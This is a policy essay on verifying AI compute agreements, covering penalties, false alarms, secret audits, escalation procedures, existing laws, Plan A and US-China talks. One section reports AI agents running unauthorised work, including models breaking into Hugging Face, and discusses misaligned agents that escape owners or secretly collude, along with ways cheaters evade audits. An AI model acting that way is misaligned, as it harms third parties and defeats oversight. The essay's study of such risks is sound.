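If a company expects a forbidden training run to earn it $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40 percent, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter it, counting lost business as well as fines. At a 95 percent chance, about $2.1 billion is enough. These figures assume the company keeps its gains after being caught. If inspectors could make it delete the model and give up the profits, a further penalty of just over $3 billion would deter it at a 40 percent chance of detection.

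The verifier must also be able to establish what caused the anomalies it detects. If inspectors notice 95 percent of violations but can prove only a tenth of those, the company has a 9.5 percent chance of being punished, and the penalty must exceed $21 billion to deter cheating. Better evidence about the cause of an anomaly could therefore deter more cheating than additional checks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for audits of companies that handle personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits. The authors recommend better recognition and better-chosen targets over more auditors. In their example, however, perfect recognition would raise the yearly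 chance only to 40 percent, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64 percent, so improving recognition is the better investment only if it costs much less.

Raising the penalty may achieve less than the formula implies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it, discusses a "paradox of penalties". In the simplest version of such a game, a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often and leaves the rate of compliance unchanged. An auditor who wants to save effort checks just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. If cheating would gain the violator $2 billion, the auditor needs to check 40 percent of the time when the penalty is $5 billion, but only 10 percent of the time when it is $20 billion.

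Researchers have debated whether the paradox also holds in repeated games and games with more players. An agreement could avoid it by fixing the number of checks in advance, so the inspecting body could not cut back when violations seemed unlikely.

### Ten false alarms for each real one

Aumann and Lindell's definition allows a protocol to announce that a party cheated only if it really did. Inspectors of a compute cluster would have no such guarantee. Suppose they check 10,000 records a day, of which 0.01 percent are real violations. The check catches every violation but also raises an alarm for 0.1 percent of innocent records. On an average day, this gives

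10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 real alarm, and

9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms.

Although the check correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent records, an alarm has only about a 9 percent chance of being real. Inspectors would face about 3,650 false alarms a year. Inspecting the company's code after each one would expose a great many secrets.

A second check can make it much more likely that a flagged record is a real violation. If it confirms every real violation and clears 99 percent of the innocent records, ten days of checks will produce ten real violations and only one false alarm. This works when false alarms come from random faults, such as an error in a chip's memory, but not when they come from a bug in the logging software, because the second check would probably find the same mismatch.

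### Could a cheater hide among the false alarms?

One reader of Cankaya's draft doubted that any escalation procedure could stop a cheater from hiding violations among false alarms, because the detector's error rate limits how well anyone can identify the cause of an alarm.

The objection applies mainly to AI inspectors, which have to make judgements. A comparison of fingerprints is exact, and a mismatch has only a few innocent causes. An agreement could therefore count the two kinds of alarm separately and let an AI inspector's judgement trigger only further review. Frequent mistakes by AI inspectors would then not excuse a missing record. A ban on certain uses would still be hard to enforce, because it depends on the inspectors' judgements.

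Cankaya also wants tests before deployment to find the typical false alarms and their causes. Suppose the tests show that ten false alarms a day are normal, and a cheater then causes one more each day. Nobody would notice the extra alarm on a single day, because the daily count often varies by three or more. But over 100 days, the verifier would expect about 1,000 alarms, give or take 32, and find about 1,100. It would have good reason to suspect a problem, though it would not yet know which alarms were real.

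A hundred days may be too long, since 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The owner could also deliberately cause faults during the tests to make a high fault rate look normal. To prevent this, the verifier could run some of the tests on its own equipment.

### Keeping the audit dates secret

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor who checks only some of the figures. The auditor chooses a plan first and the company responds with its own, as in some models from game theory. The simulation omits costs and rewards, so it cannot show which plan would be best for either side. It uses synthetic data and is set in European regulation of online platforms, not computing.

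In one test, the company overstated its figure by five percentage points, but only in rounds when it knew there would be no audit. None of the five audit plans caught it. When the auditor instead picked four rounds at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations, usually within the first few rounds, whether the company overstated every figure or tried to guess the audit dates.

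In both cases, the company lied in most rounds. A company that lied only once would have a two-in-three chance of escaping detection in four random audits. Secret audit dates are therefore better at exposing a continuing violation than a single short one.

The simulation also shows how a tolerance for error can protect a cheater. When the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's allowance for chance grew from about 3 to 10 percentage points, and the overstatement passed. A minimum sample size caught this but would also have flagged honest companies with few cases. For a compute cluster, the equivalent would be a minimum standard for records, so that an owner could not get a larger allowance by keeping poor ones.

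A stricter standard of proof also has a drawback. Over four regular audits, the auditor's usual test wrongly flagged about one in six honest companies at least once. A stricter test reduced this to one in 25, but took an average of 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to detect a company that chose the most flattering of several estimates.

Keeping dates secret matters most for checks that inspectors make in person, such as counting chips. It matters less for stored records, because the owner commits to those before it learns which ones the verifier will select. The verifier still cannot wait too long to check the records, because, as Cankaya notes, consequences have to come in time for deterrence to work.

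### Who orders a follow-up, and what happens next

If a company has volunteered for an audit, the auditor can usually do little more than report an unexplained discrepancy. A national regulator could have the legal power to order an inspection. For an agreement between the United States and China, the article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical technical secretariat run jointly by both governments. The secretariat would compare records of chip use with the chip inventory and request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and on the consequences.

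The inspected state could refuse such a request, and a secretariat run by two rivals could reach a deadlock. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by letting one state demand an inspection that only a large majority can stop, but an agreement between two states has no majority to appeal to. The agreement could instead make each step follow automatically from the one before. For example:

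1. The owner has one day to explain the anomaly and supply a second copy or corrected settings.
2. The auditing environment repeats the check and examines more records from the same machines and dates.
3. Inspectors visit the site while the owner pauses the affected machines and preserves their disks.
4. Independent assessors examine the relevant code and interview staff.
5. The inspecting body declares a technical fault or a violation.

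Each step would reveal more than the previous one, so most false alarms should be resolved early. Cankaya says the procedure must reliably establish either technical error or malice, but leaves its details out of the draft because they are partly political. If the evidence were still unclear after the fourth step, the inspecting body would still have to choose between the two findings, and the agreement would need to specify who bears the burden of proof.

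Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make it a procedural violation for an owner to refuse to cooperate with the investigation. Inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The verifier could then penalise the owner without proving what its chips had computed.

Proposed penalties for companies and their staff include fines and, under the American bill to ban superintelligence, up to 20 years in prison. A state might lose the use of chips it had placed in a neutral country, or the other side might shut off the state's chips remotely. The simplest response is to leave the agreement and resume unrestricted AI work, but this is a poor answer to a small violation because it removes the limits on both sides. A threat to pause one cluster or double the number of inspections would be easier to believe than a threat to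 leave.

Penalties of any size may fail to deter a state that expects a forbidden run to give it a lasting advantage over its rival. In that case, the verifier would have to detect the run early enough to stop it.

### When the owner's AI agents break the rule

An owner may also fail a check because its AI agents ran work that nobody had authorised. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without permission.

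Deterrence may fail in such a case because the threatened penalty, such as a fine, falls on the owner, not the agent. Another reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that deterrence only works on an adversary that cares what happens after it is caught, and a misaligned model (one whose goals conflict with its owner's) may not. If an agent's only goal is to finish its current task, the threat of being shut down afterwards would not deter it.

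*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that withstand highly capable AI adversaries.

The response to agents therefore has to rely more on containment than on punishment. Cutting off communication can stop agents even if the threat of it would not have deterred them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), a paper on stopping groups of agents from secretly working together, recommends increasing the restrictions as the evidence becomes stronger. A weak warning sign would lead to closer monitoring, and moderately strong evidence from an audit could lead to limits on the agents' communication. Auditors could also separate some of the agents for testing, or replay an episode under changed conditions to see whether they coordinate again.

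Penalties can still give the owner a reason to control its agents. If an agreement excused all unauthorised work by agents, a dishonest owner could order a forbidden run and blame it on them. The job log might show which agent started the run, but the owner could have given the instruction outside the recorded system. It would be safer to hold owners responsible for everything that runs on their chips, with a much smaller penalty if they report an incident promptly. Without the smaller penalty, an honest owner whose agents had escaped would have a strong reason to hide the escape.

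## Introducing inspections in stages

Penalizing owners requires an authority with the power to do so. An inspection regime would have to start from powers and commitments that governments and companies adopted for other purposes.

### What existing laws and promises cover

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

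An auditor checking compliance with such a framework would mainly compare a company's conduct with its own promises. The cluster would matter only if the framework covered the use of computing, as it would under Larsen and Dean's idea of including compute disclosures.

The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The documents must state how much computing was used to train a model, but developers do not have to account for every other use of their chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2025 that recent rules had focused on the institutional side of verification.

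On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure managers fix any problems.

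The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor tests or whether the public sees the results, so an audit could satisfy the accord without counting chips.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. These evaluators could get closer to the cluster than the other auditors, since Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures on how it allocates its compute. But they would depend on the company's records, and the company could withdraw their access.

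| Measure | Legally binding | What outsiders can learn about the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Yes | Whatever the company's framework or incident reports cover |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The computing used to train a model |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing specified |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The company's own figures, if it shares them |
| US rules on chip exports and rentals | Yes | Who has chips abroad, but not what they compute |

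According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government also acted against a single model in 2026, when it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over concerns about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. Officials can enforce such a ban by watching what the company sells.

Two bills in Congress would give officials more information about AI companies' internal work. Fist and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can speed up AI research without being prompted. These reports would show officials where an inspection might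 be worthwhile, but the reporting requirements would not give inspectors a way to check the chips.

### Starting with company disclosures

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would start with audited disclosures of how companies use their computing power. A company could begin with its existing staff and records, and Congress could later require the disclosures.

Rodriguez and Cox list other early steps in their summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. These include chip tracking, whistleblower protections, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how companies divide their computing, such as 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox also call on engineers to build retrofit kits that would restrict existing clusters to inference.

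Voluntary reporting is probably the fastest way to get information, but the first reports would come from the companies most willing to share it. They would also show their competitors how much they spend on research. Making the reports compulsory early would remove both problems and let auditors practice before a slowdown gave companies a strong reason to cheat.

### Starting with research and preparation

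The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would build the tools first and restrict research only if it passed a danger threshold. In its full report, IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to develop verification tools, with several tasks:

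- set up hardware testbeds for government, companies and nonprofit groups
- run prize competitions with money from philanthropists
- coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

The government research funders DARPA and the National Science Foundation would start their own programmes. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other state's cooperation, and these methods would be useful even if negotiations failed.

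A demonstration in a working data centre would show how often honest checks fail and how much the equipment slows the work, which can't be learned from designs on paper. But a successful demonstration would not give anyone the right to inspect a company's other clusters. If Congress waited for the results before considering whether to grant that right, the tools could be ready years before the law was.

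### Plan A

Plan A begins with the US-China deal on AI chips described earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, so that factories sell only to licensed customers. They then search for existing chips, and finally move nearly all of them to licensed sites, which each side's auditors can inspect.

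The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a state would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the hidden 1.5 percent. That may be good enough for Plan A, which aims to prevent a decisive lead, but it would not enforce a low FLOP ceiling. Out of 2 million H100s, 1.5 percent is 30,000, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three months at a realistic speed.

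Plan A also depends on speed after the agreement starts. The hidden chips become more dangerous with time as better methods let smaller clusters train the same model, and treaties break down. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The plan therefore lets both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together from the early 2030s, instead of keeping a permanent freeze.

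### Stopping first

A more drastic option is to shut clusters down immediately and restart them only once there are tools to monitor them. Inspectors would not have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, because any heavy use would break the rule and an idle cluster draws little power. This would provide assurance soonest at known sites, but it would not reveal hidden ones.

It would also be expensive. Colossus 1 cost an estimated $9.3 billion. If it has a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes about $155 million, not counting lost sales. Users would lose services that nobody considers dangerous.

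Scher and colleagues propose a less severe version, an agreement that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current AI applications. The inference-only retrofit kits could also preserve this access by letting a cluster serve users while its owner waits for approval to train again. Companies would then have a commercial reason to help finish the monitoring tools, whereas under the Institute for Progress plan they could keep training if the tools were late.

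### Time and cost estimates

Published estimates range from weeks to years, largely because they measure different parts of the job:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | A small team of engineers for a few months | One demonstration gateway for network traffic | Comparatively cheap parts |
| Cankaya | Weeks or months, at under 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware | Deploying a monitoring system | Ready-made parts, suppliers who can expand quickly, guarded sites |
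| Astral Codex Ten | One to two years | Getting Plan A's monitoring technology ready | Technology already close to completion |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years | Verifying rules on AI work in data centres | Serious effort, purpose-built devices, a data centre both sides have checked |

Cankaya's figures are design targets rather than forecasts. In the working paper, Cankaya argues that companies and governments will accept monitoring only if it is cheap, and sets 1 percent as the ideal. For Colossus 1, 10 percent would be $930 million, the same as the cost of six idle months in the calculation above. One percent would be $93 million, which is less than the cost of three idle weeks. Network taps at the edge of a data centre would cost far less than either figure, but they are only one part of the system.

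Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about the problem. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that an agreement must cover secret military and intelligence work. They are more optimistic about governments. Their summary table lists rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The five years begin when governments commit money and people, and a dispute over the neutral site could use up much of that time.

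Whether the tools will be ready in time depends on how fast AI advances. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, tools that take two years to develop, starting in December 2026, would be ready at about the same time as the danger arrives. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. On that schedule, even a five-year programme could finish in time if it began immediately.

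Cankaya's design separates recording from checking, so taps could start storing hashes before the auditing environment is ready. The owner would have to keep the underlying data in the meantime. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, that is an estimated 6.5 petabytes a day, or nearly 200 petabytes for each month of delay. Early recording would therefore be more practical at a few test sites than everywhere.

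### Funding and pilot tests in late 2026

The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. Cankaya writes that a shortage of people and the lack of a shared goal are holding back the research.

Some of the money comes from philanthropy. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology. This gives him a closer view of the work but makes his estimate of one to two years less independent.

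Amodo Design's pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed, both described earlier, come closest to a trial of the whole process, but they involve racks and servers rather than data centres with 100,000 chips. IFP's verifiable data centre would fill much of the gap between these scales, but it is still only a recommendation.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun talking about AI, but not about inspections. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's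 State Council uses "AI Dialogue".

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was under way and that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Even the warning channel requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff to the job. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule could meet the first requirement in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to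 the most the current relationship allows.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Trump told reporters that they would also create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). But on the day of the meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

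The announced terms do not include counting chips or admitting inspectors. Each government would decide what to report through the channel, so neither would have a way to know if the other left out an incident. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. These could begin with tests on equipment that neither side considers secret.

Export controls complicate such talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. According to Mint, the Treasury, which leads the dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. China could reasonably suspect that chip records collected for an agreement would help the United States enforce its export controls.

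### The case against building the regime

Some critics doubt that the danger is great enough to justify these measures. IFP's own review finds mixed evidence on whether automated research is already speeding up AI. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress has sped up with its latest models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Slower progress could also delay new medicines and economic growth. A government that took these doubts seriously could still pay for research and testbeds, but it would have little reason to stop clusters now.

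A second objection is that countries outside the regime would gain an advantage. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If only American companies had to slow down, Chinese companies could catch up.

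An agreement with China would not fully answer this objection. Plan A predicts that China would accept partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. American opponents could reject the deal for the same reason. Supporters of the deal would have to persuade them that an unrestricted race is more dangerous than losing the lead, and the mixed evidence on acceleration makes that harder.

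Countries that join neither side pose less of a problem for now. *Introducing Plan A* treats their participation as desirable but not strictly necessary, because none of them alone could do much with AI. That would change if better chips and methods made it possible to train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's hardware.

Opponents also fear misuse of the regulator's power. An inspecting body would know how all major developers use their computing, and might be able to stop their work. Officials could use that power to harm political rivals or favour certain companies. Large companies could also support expensive monitoring requirements because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. One of IFP's five criteria for policy is therefore to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

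Plan A is especially open to this criticism because it gives inspectors so much authority. Courts, legislators and rival parties would need ways to check the inspectors. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it is especially uncertain about how the United States should govern AI at home, and it asks others to propose improvements.

IFP argues against doing nothing, on the grounds that a crisis could lead to worse rules. After a serious accident, frightened politicians might ban new data centres, which would slow useful work along with dangerous research. This is a good reason to develop the tools early, but it does not settle who should control them.

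These objections apply least to a chip register. Governments already want one to catch smugglers, and it need not reveal what any company computes. Stronger powers could expire after the first trials, so that inspectors would have to ask legislators to renew them.
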